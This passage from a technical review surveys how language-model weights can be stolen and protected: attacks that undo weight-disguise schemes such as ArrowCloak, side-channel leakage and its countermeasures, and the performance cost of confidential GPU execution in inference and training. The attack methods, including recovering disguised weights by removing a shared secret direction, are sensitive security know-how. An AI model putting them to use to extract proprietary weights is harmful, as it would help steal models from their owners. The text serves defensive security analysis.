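which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The disguised column scores 0.9996 against (3, 4), and 0.03 against another public column, (4, −3). An attacker can therefore tell which column it came from.

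*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) used this to attack five widely used lightweight methods of disguising weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack. After matching the columns, the attacker queries the protected model and uses its outputs to rescale the columns. This produces a working substitute built largely from the original model's weights.

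*Game of Arrows* also proposed a remedy, called ArrowCloak, which turns each arrow by adding a different multiple of one secret vector v:

disguised column i = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.

Because v is the same for every column, the TEE can remove its effect with little computation. The disguise reduced the original attack to roughly what an attacker could achieve without seeing the weights. Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that much of modern cryptography relies on.

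Liu and colleagues reject that argument. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but *Game of Arrows* only rewrote its own formula to resemble that problem. *MOSAIC*, a preprint from July 2026, also found a flaw in the argument. A scheme with a faulty proof can still be secure, so Liu and colleagues also attacked ArrowCloak itself.

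The attack exploits the shared vector, v. Adding v to thousands of columns stretches the set along one direction, which singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds easily. In three models, the estimated direction was never more than 0.032 degrees off. The attacker removes this direction from both the public and the disguised columns, then matches them as before. The attack needs no outputs from the protected model and took 11.5 seconds for BERT-base, a small language model.

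Across six combinations of model and task, the attack restored at least 99.92% of the columns to their original positions. The copy of GPT-2 gave the same answer as the original on 97.9% of test sentences, and the copy of BERT on 99.5%. These are small, old models, and the attacker had the public version from which each was made. With a separately trained GPT-2 instead, the attack matched only 0.09% of the columns. It therefore doesn't work on models trained from scratch, though the attack on stored noise does.

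A designer could add more secret vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, with a task that has two possible answers:

| Secret vectors | TEE's correction work, as a share of doing every protected multiplication itself | Answers on which copy and original agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

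The copy becomes useless only when the TEE is doing as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

### Whether a better disguise would work

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why this keeps happening in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide them well, but correcting for those numbers would again cost the TEE a full multiplication. Designers therefore choose disguises with a simple structure. Zhou and colleagues show that the weight disguises in seven published schemes, including Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, all fit one formula:

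disguised W = (W + S + L)DΠ.

S changes a few entries, L adds multiples of a few shared vectors, D rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them. None of these operations mixes one column with another, so each column's direction stays mostly the same.

The Collapse attack uses the public original model and up to 1% of the task's training data. Against the full formula, it also uses at least four differently disguised versions of each matrix. Changing the device's secrets regularly is normally good practice, but here it gives the attacker these versions, which they can compare to separate the disguise from the weights.

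Zhou and colleagues tested five of the schemes and the full formula on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The attacker's substitutes averaged 90% to 91% accuracy, compared with 91% for someone who had the real weights and 62.5% for someone who had only the public model and the same training data.

They then proposed a disguise that mixes both rows and columns. The Collapse attack averaged 62% against it, no better than ignoring the disguised weights, though it still reached 67% on one small Qwen model, compared with 51% without the weights. More importantly, they tested only this existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and ArrowCloak also looked strong against the attack it was designed to stop. They don't claim that the new disguise is secure in general.

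The method is also still slow. The prototype took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT with the new disguise. The GPU's multiplications took about 5 milliseconds, and disguising, moving and restoring data took nearly all the rest, so a faster GPU would make almost no difference. The TEE ran Python, so its code could be made faster.

Designers are still proposing new schemes. *Amulet* (2025) aims for fast shielded inference on customers' devices. It cites *Game of Arrows*, but none of the attacks above was tested on *Amulet*.

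### Hiding where the weights are

*CloakLM*, from June 2026, disguises the layout of the weights in GPU memory instead of their values. Serving software such as vLLM normally stores weights in large unbroken blocks in a predictable order, which helps a thief interpret a raw copy. *CloakLM* shuffles weights within and between layers and scatters the memory pages that hold them. The program running the model uses a map to find each weight, but a thief who copies the memory without the map gets fragments. The system also regulates traffic on the PCIe link to slow copying.

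It is meant for servers, where the model's owner rents a virtual machine and trusts the software inside it. The attacker is outside, in one of three positions:

- On another machine or virtual machine in the same data centre. *CloakLM* cites TunnelS, an attack in which a host with driver-level access copied GPU memory while the PCIe link was idle.
- On another customer's GPU, connected to the same network of GPUs.
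- At the server itself, with a device that records the PCIe link, as Zhu and colleagues did in *Hermes Attack*.

The designers, at Georgia Tech, report near-normal speed on Llama and Qwen models. This is plausible because the GPU does the same multiplications as before and no TEE has to correct the results.

The protection is correspondingly weaker. *CloakLM* describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It does not claim to protect against attackers who control the host's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) or the firmware, so a dishonest cloud operator or the owner of a phone could defeat it. It also does not claim to protect against anyone who can read the map. The attacker in *GPUBreach* gains control of the GPU's page tables, which are part of that map, so *CloakLM* would probably only slow that attacker down.

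Scattered fragments may also be fairly easy to reassemble. A fragment the size of a 2 MB memory page holds about a million 16-bit weights, and scattering doesn't change their values. If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker could work out where each fragment belongs by comparing its weights with the original, much as *Game of Arrows* did with columns. Shuffling the weights within each layer would make this harder, but the attacks on TransLinkGuard suggest that shuffling alone is not enough.

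## What reduces the leakage itself?

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but side channels arise when the GPU computes with them. A defender can either prevent the attacker from observing the side-channel signal or make that signal independent of the weights.

### Shared hardware and sensor readings

Co-tenant attacks need two customers on the same hardware, so the simplest defence is not to share it. Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) call this the conservative choice in *Telekine*, their design for protecting work on cloud GPUs. They also want the GPU to clear its registers, caches and memory between users.

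The entries below follow from how each attack works, since few of the papers tested a defence.

| Measure | Attacks it would stop | Attacks it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A whole GPU for each customer | *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*; contention between MIG partitions; bit flips in another customer's GPU memory | Delays in shared CPU memory; congestion on shared PCIe or NVLink connections; *GPUBreach*'s takeover of the host |
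| A whole server for each customer | All of the co-tenant attacks | The operator; probes and antennas |
| MIG partitions | *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* | *PAGE404* and other attacks on the parts that partitions share |
| Clearing memory between users | *LeftoverLocals* | Timing attacks while both customers are active |
| Restricting performance counters | *Leaky DNN* | Attacks that only need a clock |
| Restricting power and temperature readings | *Energon* | The operator; anyone with a probe |

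Exclusive use of a GPU adds little cost for a large language model, which fills one or more GPUs anyway. It is expensive for a small model like Llama 3.2 1B, which would leave most of an 80 GB card's memory unused.

*Energon* suggests that manufacturers restrict power and temperature readings to administrators and show other users only figures such as memory use. The researchers did not test this, and memory use still reveals roughly how many weights a model has.

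Another option is to make the power readings coarser. One reading per minute would hide the step in power that each new word produces, but not the average, and models of different sizes drew visibly different amounts of power throughout *Energon*'s recordings. So the values need rounding too. On a 300 W card, rounding to the nearest 50 W leaves seven possible readings. Nobody seems to have measured how well an attacker could still identify models from such coarse readings.

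### Fixed-size, fixed-rate communication

None of this stops the operator, whose software can record when each GPU program starts and finishes. Hunt and colleagues showed that these times can reveal a user's data even if it is encrypted. They ran an image classifier on an AMD card and trained a second model to predict what was in each picture from the timing alone. It was right 78% of the time with two kinds of picture and 42% with four, compared with 50% and 25% for random guessing. They suspected that the card's speed depended on how many multiplications involved a zero. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs.

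Telekine removes the pattern by sending the same amount of traffic at the same times, whatever the GPU is doing. The application runs on the user's own computer and sends encrypted commands to the GPU through the cloud server:

1. A library on the user's computer sorts the commands into queues: one for starting GPU programs, one for sending data and one for fetching results.
2. It pads every start command to 320 bytes, and splits or pads every data transfer to a standard size, which was 1 MB in the tests.
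3. It sends a fixed number of each at fixed intervals. For the image networks, this was 512 start commands every 15 milliseconds and one transfer in each direction every 30.
4. If a queue runs short, it sends dummy commands that do nothing or transfers of meaningless data.

A GPU program normally waits for its data, and an observer could see that wait. Telekine therefore sends data and start commands independently and attaches a tag to each block of data. A small program on the GPU waits for the right tag before starting the main computation. The user's computer fetches a result by copying the same buffer at every interval until the expected tag appears.

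The fixed schedule delays small jobs most. These are the times for ResNet, one of the three image networks tested, with a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds there and back:

| Images processed together | Ordinary cloud GPU | With Telekine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 273 ms | 13.7× |
| 8 | 42 ms | 270 ms | 6.4× |
| 64 | 233 ms | 389 ms | 1.7× |
| 256 | 988 ms | 1,195 ms | 1.2× |

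Training the three neural networks took 10% to 22% longer than on a local GPU, and 30% to 109% longer when the network delay was 50 milliseconds. The data transfers use 533 megabits per second, or nearly 6 TB per day, even when there is nothing to send.

Hunt and colleagues ran these tests on real AMD graphics cards, but no GPU had a TEE at the time, so they only simulated the overhead of one. The design also needs a GPU that accepts dummy commands, takes commands from the queue at a steady pace and doesn't signal when a program has finished.

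Telekine protects the user's data, not the weights, but its method could also hide a model's architecture while the model loads. Sending Llama 3.2 1B in 1 MB pieces would take about 2,500 identical transfers, which would reveal the model's total size but not the sizes of its matrices. Dummy transfers could disguise the total size too. Hiding the length of an answer is harder, because the dummy traffic would have to continue for as long as the longest possible answer would take. Telekine lets the user decide whether to hide the total running time.

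### Shielding

Defences against radiation and power measurements mostly come from work on cryptographic chips. Researchers have tried them on neural networks running on microcontrollers, on FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) and on a small Google accelerator. There appears to be no published test of them on a GPU running a neural network, and no implementation from 2025 or 2026 that covers a large language model.

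These defences can help even if they only weaken the signal, because halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces an attacker needs, for example from 6.25 million to 25 million.

Horvath and colleagues write that a metal shield would stop the leakage they measured from a distance, though they didn't test one. A shield is less useful against someone who owns the device and can open it. A shield around the chip also leaves the power cable exposed, where Maia and colleagues held their sensor. Mohammadi and colleagues mention filters that smooth out changes in the power draw.

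How much a shield helps depends on the source of the noise. If a shield cuts the radiation to a tenth of its strength and most of the noise comes from the attacker's receiver, the correlation also falls to about a tenth, and the attack from 1 metre away would need 200 million traces instead of 2 million. But if most of the noise comes from other threads on the same chip, a shield this weak could achieve very little, because it weakens signal and noise equally and the correlation hardly changes.

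A chip can also generate noise deliberately, but this uses extra power. Halving the correlation requires doubling the standard deviation of the noise, so the added noise must have three times the variance of the existing noise. Because a GPU is already noisy, that is a large amount to add.

### Shuffling the order of operations

A sum comes out the same in any order, so a chip can do its multiplications in a new random order each time. The attacker then doesn't know which moment in a trace belongs to which weight. If there are n possible positions, a given weight is used at any one of them in only 1/n of the traces. The correlation at that position falls by a factor of n, so the number of traces needed rises by a factor of n². If the attacker adds up all n positions, the sum always contains the signal but has n times the noise power, so the number of traces needed rises only by a factor of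 n.

Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, shuffled the order of the multiplications in a tiny network on a microcontroller. Without this protection, a few hundred traces were enough to recover a weight. With it, 50,000 traces revealed only the weight's sign. Shuffling slowed the network by 4% to 10%. The paper leaves other ways of processing the traces to future work, so a better attack might succeed with the same traces.

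The shuffling can itself leak. Earlier versions used division to choose each random position, and Ganesan and colleagues showed that the power draw during the division revealed the position. An attacker could then put the pieces of each trace back in order. Puškáč and colleagues disguised the numbers in this step with secret multipliers.

Researchers disagree about whether shuffling could work on a GPU. Horvath and colleagues expect it to hinder attackers significantly. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) consider shuffling incompatible with GPUs because it assumes that a chip does one multiplication at a time.

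That objection applies within a single Tensor Core instruction, which on the RTX 4090 adds eight products at once. But a sum of 2,048 products in Llama 3.2 1B takes 256 such instructions, and a program could run them in random order. By the reasoning above, an attacker would need between 256 and 65,536 times as many traces. They would also no longer know the previous partial sum, which they need to predict how many bits flip. Nobody appears to have built this, so its effect on speed is unknown.

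A related defence, MACPruning, randomly skips some of the less important calculations, so the traces no longer line up. *Double Strike* (2026) presents an attack that breaks defences of this type.

### Switching between versions of a layer

Kurian and colleagues worked on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator whose hardware they couldn't change. They trained several versions of each layer that work in any combination, and added a penalty during training to keep the versions different. Each time the model runs, the chip uses a randomly chosen version of each layer.

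Protecting the first two layers of an EfficientNet image classifier with three versions of each reduced the peak score on the standard leakage test by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second. Accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 87.1%, but each image took 62 milliseconds instead of 20, and training took 2.7 times as long.

In a small digit-recognition network, using eight very different versions brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5, the usual threshold for leakage, but the first layer still reached 42. This test used 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the researchers' main tests on this network. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a score of 4.5 would become about 10 with 100,000.

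Kurian and colleagues measured leakage but did not try to steal the weights. Since any combination of versions works, a thief needs only one version of each layer. With three versions, a given one is in use a third of the time, so the attack should take about nine times as many traces. The first attack on the Jetson Orin Nano averaged 300,000 traces per weight, so the new total would be 2.7 million, or roughly a day of recording. That delay is useful for a cheap device but does little to protect a valuable model.

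### Masking

Masking splits each weight into two random shares, w = a + b. The chip picks a new a for every run, sets b to w − a, and multiplies each share by the input separately:

wx = ax + bx.

Suppose a weight w of 3 is split into two numbers, a and b, that add up to 3, and the input is 5. If a is 10, then b is −7, and multiplying each by the input gives 50 and −35, which add up to 15. The next time, a might be −4 and b 7, giving −20 and 35, which also add up to 15. Because a, b and their products change each time, guessing w no longer helps the attacker predict any one of them.

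This hides the weight completely only if the chip uses whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, because every value of b is then equally likely whatever w is. Ordinary floating-point numbers don't have this property.

Masking a matrix multiplication is simple because the whole layer splits in the same way, into two ordinary multiplications. The non-linear step that follows is harder. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves the total of 15 unchanged, but applying it separately to the shares 50 and −35 gives 50 and 0, which add up to 50. The chip must determine whether the total is negative without putting that total in a register, so it has to work through the shares bit by bit. Language models also use exponentials, divisions and square roots, which are harder still.

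If the results also stay split, the next layer multiplies each of a weight's two shares by each of an input's two shares, which takes four multiplications. With k shares each, it takes k², so *Double Strike* describes the overhead of masking as quadratic.

Masking forces the attacker to combine the signals from both shares. In the standard analysis, the number of traces needed then grows roughly as 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.002, the attacker needs more than a trillion traces, which would take over 2,000 years to record at the speed of the attack on the older Jetson board. Masking therefore works best on chips with a lot of noise, such as GPUs.

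The published masking designs are for small networks on special hardware. Puškáč and colleagues report that the first took twice as long to run as an unprotected network. A later version that masked the entire network took 3.5 times as long and 5.9 times the chip area. Its designers then reduced the overhead of masking by building the network around wrap-around arithmetic, but other researchers broke that design using changes in power draw caused by heat.

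On a GPU, replacing the shares might add the most overhead. If a and b never changed, an attacker could recover each one like an ordinary weight and add them to get the original weight. For a model with 140 GB of weights, using new shares for every token would require reading 280 GB and writing 280 GB, four times the usual memory traffic. The real figure would be higher, because each share needs enough digits to hold the finished sum. Changing the shares every thousand tokens would add far less traffic, but the attacker could then average a thousand recordings of the same shares.

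## What does confidential execution cost, and does it extend to training?

A confidential GPU multiplies matrices at almost its normal speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a paper from the confidential-computing company Phala, measured 99.8% of normal speed on a B300, one of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. Protection adds time when data or commands enter or leave the chip. Measured losses therefore range from almost nothing to more than a third of a server's throughput (the tokens or requests it handles per second), depending mainly on how often the software communicates with the GPU.

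### Where the time goes

Encryption and the staging buffer slow down transfers to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server, with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and off. Large transfers to the GPU ran at about 10 GB per second with protection and 51.6 GB per second without it. Extra threads don't help, because the encryption for each GPU runs on a single CPU core. With 16 threads, the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second. Setting up the cipher also adds a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds to each small transfer, regardless of its size.

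Confidential execution also makes starting a GPU program slower, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. Each start took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it. A language model may need about 180 starts per token. In a test program that imitated this pattern, protection lengthened one step from 2.6 milliseconds to 6.4. Recording the sequence of GPU programs as a CUDA graph, which the CPU starts with one command, avoids most of this delay. With the whole step in one graph, protection added only 4% to the step's running time.

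The largest slowdown comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving software normally does this while the GPU starts on the next token, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. With unmodified SGLang, a common serving program, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on one B200 lost 34% to 39% of its throughput. At the highest load, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, which in one test cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without confidential mode.

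Encrypting the links between GPUs also slows a model that is split across several of them. Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, which reduced its bandwidth by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The paper reports a 10% loss for the operation that adds up results from several GPUs, but the speeds it lists, 185 and 156 GB per second, work out to a 16% loss.

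Confidential mode defends against side channels by restricting the GPU's fine-grained timers, which an attacker could use to measure delays that depend on secret data. Serving software uses the same timers to find the fastest version of each GPU program, so without another clock it may choose a slower one. Other overheads are small. Confidential mode reserves 700 MB of memory on the B200 and draws no extra power, and Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds for attestation, with the verifier on the same machine.

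### Why large batches lose less

Servers process several requests together in a batch. A larger batch takes longer to compute, but the number of GPU programs to start stays about the same. If a step normally takes T milliseconds and protection adds c, then

increase in step time = c / T.

For a Qwen model with 9 billion weights handling eight requests, confidential execution added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, making it about 50% longer. With a batch large enough to make the normal step take 15 milliseconds, the same 2.3 milliseconds would add only 15%. Long prompts reduce the relative overhead in the same way. If the weights stay in GPU memory, the slow link to the CPU hardly matters, because only the text and a few commands cross it.

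Traffic between GPUs, by contrast, grows with the batch. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, on eight B200s. The loss was close to zero with up to eight requests and about 5% with 64 or more. It was also larger for short answers, at 14% for 256 tokens and 1% for 2,048 tokens, because reading the prompt causes heavy traffic between the GPUs and writing the answer causes little. In repeated runs with long answers, using four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss from about 3% to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed.

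### Why the measurements disagree

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Confidential execution reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses at larger batches and longer inputs.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on an H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential execution reduced throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential speed.

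Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because their results imply that requests arrived five to seven times as fast as the GPU could finish them, so most of the wait was in a queue. They did not investigate which part of the system caused the slowdown. Their CPU, models and load all differed from those of Chrapek and colleagues, and any of these could explain the gap.

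Schambach and colleagues measured still larger losses with Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. They report throughput overheads of 35% to 63%, and 35% to 74% more time between tokens. The two ranges fit together best if the team also divided the lost throughput by the confidential speed, which would make the real loss about 26% to 39%. The losses were probably larger partly because the team stored the weights at 8 bits on a GPU with faster memory, which made each step short, so the fixed overheads took up more of it.

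Faster hardware can increase the percentage loss for the same reason. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that the same serving software lost about 10% of its throughput on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Phala's 2026 blog post about the same measurements, *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell*, has the arithmetic right, but its title somewhat overstates the B300's performance.

| Measurement | GPU | Model and load | Throughput lost |
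|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batches | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, overloaded server | 15% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits, batches of 1 to 64 | About 26–39% |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | B300 | Ordinary (dense) models; mixture-of-experts models | 13–22%; up to 25% |
| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% |
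| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 1.5–3% |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, which agrees with the best rows of this table. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential inference, reports a similar split on Blackwell. Confidential mode increases the time per token by about 1% with adapted software, about 30% without it, and more than 100% when the server handles few requests at once. A company that installs ordinary serving software and turns on confidential mode should therefore expect to lose much more than 2% of normal performance.

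Small models can run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 7B inside CPU TEEs, where protection reduced throughput by less than 10%. A confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU at small batch sizes, and about the same at a batch size of 128. But running on the CPU keeps the weights in CPU memory, where they depend on the encryption that TEE.fail exploited.

### Loading and swapping models

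Loading a 140 GB model onto one B200 shows what the slower transfers cost. Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for encrypted transfers to the GPU, about 10 and 3.5 GB per second, and don't explain the difference. These are the loading times at each speed:

| Transfer | Speed | One load | Share of an hour | Share with 30 loads an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 s | 0.08% | 2% |
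| Encrypted, higher figure | 10 GB/s | 14 s | 0.4% | 12% |
| Encrypted, lower figure | 3.5 GB/s | 40 s | 1.1% | 33% |

Even the slowest of these is negligible for a server that loads a model once and keeps it for weeks. Splitting the model over several GPUs should also shorten the load, because each GPU has its own encrypted connection. But the software that loads the model can be much slower than the link. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that the default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on a B300, although the hardware could move the data in well under a minute.

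Loading models slows confidential mode seriously when several models take turns on one GPU. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this with three models of 16 to 27 GB on an H100. Throughput was 31% to 41% lower in confidential mode than without protection. With a 40-second deadline, the confidential server answered about half of its requests in time, compared with 70% for the ordinary one. Once a model was loaded, it ran at the same speed in both modes. The test was demanding even without protection, as the GPU spent less than half its time running models.

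A server could avoid the repeated encryption by keeping an encrypted copy of each model in CPU memory and sending that. *PipeLLM* (2024) explains that this is unsafe if done naively, because someone watching the link could recognise a model they had seen before, or replay an old transfer in place of a new one. *PipeLLM* instead predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is busy. A survey, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), reports that this brings models of up to 175 billion weights close to normal speed.

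### How much there is to protect during training

Training adds more secret data to the weights. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how changing that weight would change the error. An optimizer then adjusts the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight w: m for the gradient and v for its square. Apart from small corrections, it applies

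new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

In a common arrangement, the GPUs calculate with 16-bit weights but keep a more precise 32-bit copy, so that small adjustments don't disappear in rounding. Each weight then needs 16 bytes:

| What the GPUs store | Bytes per weight | For 70 billion weights |
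|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1.12 TB |

This would fill at least seven B200s, not counting the results each layer must keep to calculate the gradients. Developers usually spread training over many more GPUs to finish sooner, and every machine that holds part of the model needs protection.

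The training program also saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. Without the gradients, a checkpoint of this model can take up 980 GB. The checkpoint contains all the weights, so the program must encrypt it before it leaves the CVM.

Links between GPUs also carry more sensitive data in training. In data-parallel training, each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples, and the GPUs combine their gradients at every step. In sharded training, each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the other weights over the links at every step. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which leaves NVLink unencrypted, someone who tapped enough of these links could copy the whole model. Gradients need protection too, because anyone with one full checkpoint, the learning rates and every later gradient could use Adam's formula to calculate the later weights.

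### What protected training costs

Lee, Wang and colleagues studied encrypted gradient exchange in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for it, so they wrote their own GPU programs to do the encryption.

The GPUs in their tests pass gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, each exchange takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in every step each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. Training software also divides the gradients into k groups, so that it can start sending some while it calculates others. The number of operations per GPU is therefore

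4 · k · (n − 1).

GPT-2 XL, an older language model with about 1.5 billion weights, needs 142 groups of gradients, which makes 1,704 operations per training step on four GPUs. With encryption, each step took 41.6 times as long. The paper reports an average slowdown of 8.68 times across six models on four GPUs, which can't be a simple mean because two of the six slowed down more than 41-fold. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger groups reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to about 3 times. With encryption, sharded training of the same model took 21% longer on two GPUs.

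These numbers reflect encryption in software more than current hardware. The researchers checked their emulation against a real H100, but only for traffic between the CPU and one GPU. For GPT-2 XL, each GPU also processed only one example at a time, so there was little computation relative to communication.

On eight B200s with hardware encryption, Asad and Grunseid measured much smaller losses. A training step for a 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer, and a mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. With 8-bit numbers, the slowdown for the 41-billion-weight model rose to 24%. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to communication taking up more of a shorter step, but even without protection their 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one, so the cause remains unclear. Tinfoil reports that confidential mode affected training throughput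 by 18% to 32% on Blackwell. These results suggest a loss of between a tenth and a third within one machine.

Training across machines is harder, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Asad and Grunseid measured it. Normally a network card can read GPU memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. On the B200 system, confidential mode blocked this, so data had to pass through the CPU at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between machines with confidential H100s, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones.

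Suppose each machine has eight GPUs, each with its own such connection, and they split 140 GB of gradients evenly. Each GPU sends 17.5 GB, which takes about 6 seconds instead of 0.4. That is a large delay when steps take around 14 seconds, unless the software can overlap it with computation. Direct encrypted access for both GPUs and network cards would remove the detour, but Asad and Grunseid say the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for their system. NVIDIA's planned protection for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would let larger jobs stay on encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to unencrypted models but gives no measurements.

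### What changes for an eavesdropper

Training should make it harder to recover weights from radiation or power draw, though this is inferred from how correlation power analysis works rather than shown by experiment. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* both relied on the weights staying the same. At 14 seconds per step, a model in training would update its weights about 62,000 times during the ten days of recording for *BarraCUDA*'s older board.

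How much this matters depends on the learning rate, η. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about η per step. In the 16-bit format that Llama uses, the values next to 0.02 are about 0.00012 away from it. With η at 0.0001, a weight of 0.02 could reach the next value in a step or two. Developers usually lower η as training goes on. At 0.000001, the same change would take more than a hundred steps, even if every step moved the weight in the same direction.

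As with shuffling, an attacker needs many more traces when only some of them contain the signal. If a weight has the value the attacker is testing in only a tenth of the traces, and the others contribute nothing, an attack that needed 300,000 traces would need 30 million. In practice, the other traces would contribute something, because neighbouring values produce similar signals. The attacker would probably get a rough average of the weight's recent values, which might be close enough late in training, when the weights have nearly settled.

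Large training batches help an attacker, as long prompts do, because each weight multiplies thousands of tokens before it changes. But training data is usually private, and an attacker can't send chosen prompts to a training run as they could to a public chatbot. The inputs to deeper layers also depend on weights that keep changing. An attacker would do better to wait until training ends and the developer deploys the final, fixed weights.

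Training uses the same architecture at every step, which helps an attacker who only wants to identify it. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* showed this by recognising image networks during training. Encrypted links also leave the amount of traffic visible. If the GPUs exchange 140 GB of 16-bit gradients per step, the model probably has about 70 billion weights. The length of each step, the pauses for checkpoints and the duration of the run would show roughly how much computing the developer used.

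An attacker who can copy weights directly can steal them during training, even though they are still changing. A checkpoint is a complete set of weights from one point in training, and a late one may work almost as well as the finished model.

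## How does this threat compare with other ways of stealing weights?

Someone who wants a language model's weights has easier options than measuring a GPU. A stolen password, a dishonest employee or a software flaw can yield the complete file, whereas the closest published side-channel attack on a language model ranked the true value first for one weight out of three. For its 2024 study of weight theft, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed side channels as one of 38 attack methods, which it grouped into nine categories.

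### Passwords, insiders and software flaws

RAND's examples of these methods mostly involve data other than weights, but they show how much one mistake can expose. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential files because an access token covered more data than intended. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, so a leak of that size could contain several such models. The LastPass breach began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

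Weights were sometimes still exposed on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a May 2025 talk by a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, which plans defences against the most capable states.

RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model was permanently leaked. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks apparently began with someone outside the company who had received a copy legitimately.

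None of RAND's real-world examples of side-channel attacks involved stealing model weights, through a GPU or any other hardware. In one, the CIA used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from a cipher machine. In others, researchers extracted keys or passwords. The lack of an example is weak evidence that weights have never been stolen this way, because an antenna leaves no entry in a server's logs. Intelligence agencies may also be ahead of published research. The US National Security Agency knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by 1974, more than a decade before academics discovered it. But an agency that attacked a GPU would face the same noise and unknown inputs as everyone else, even with better probes and more computers.

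According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, because weights are large and side channels are slow. That argument fits covert channels better than electromagnetic attacks, in which an attacker could use one set of recordings to recover many weights. RAND points out that it also doesn't apply to keys. Even Song and colleagues' slow covert channel could send a 256-bit key in 13 seconds. Stealing a key is an indirect route to the weights, and TEE.fail, which stole an attestation key, is an example.

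### Extraction through queries

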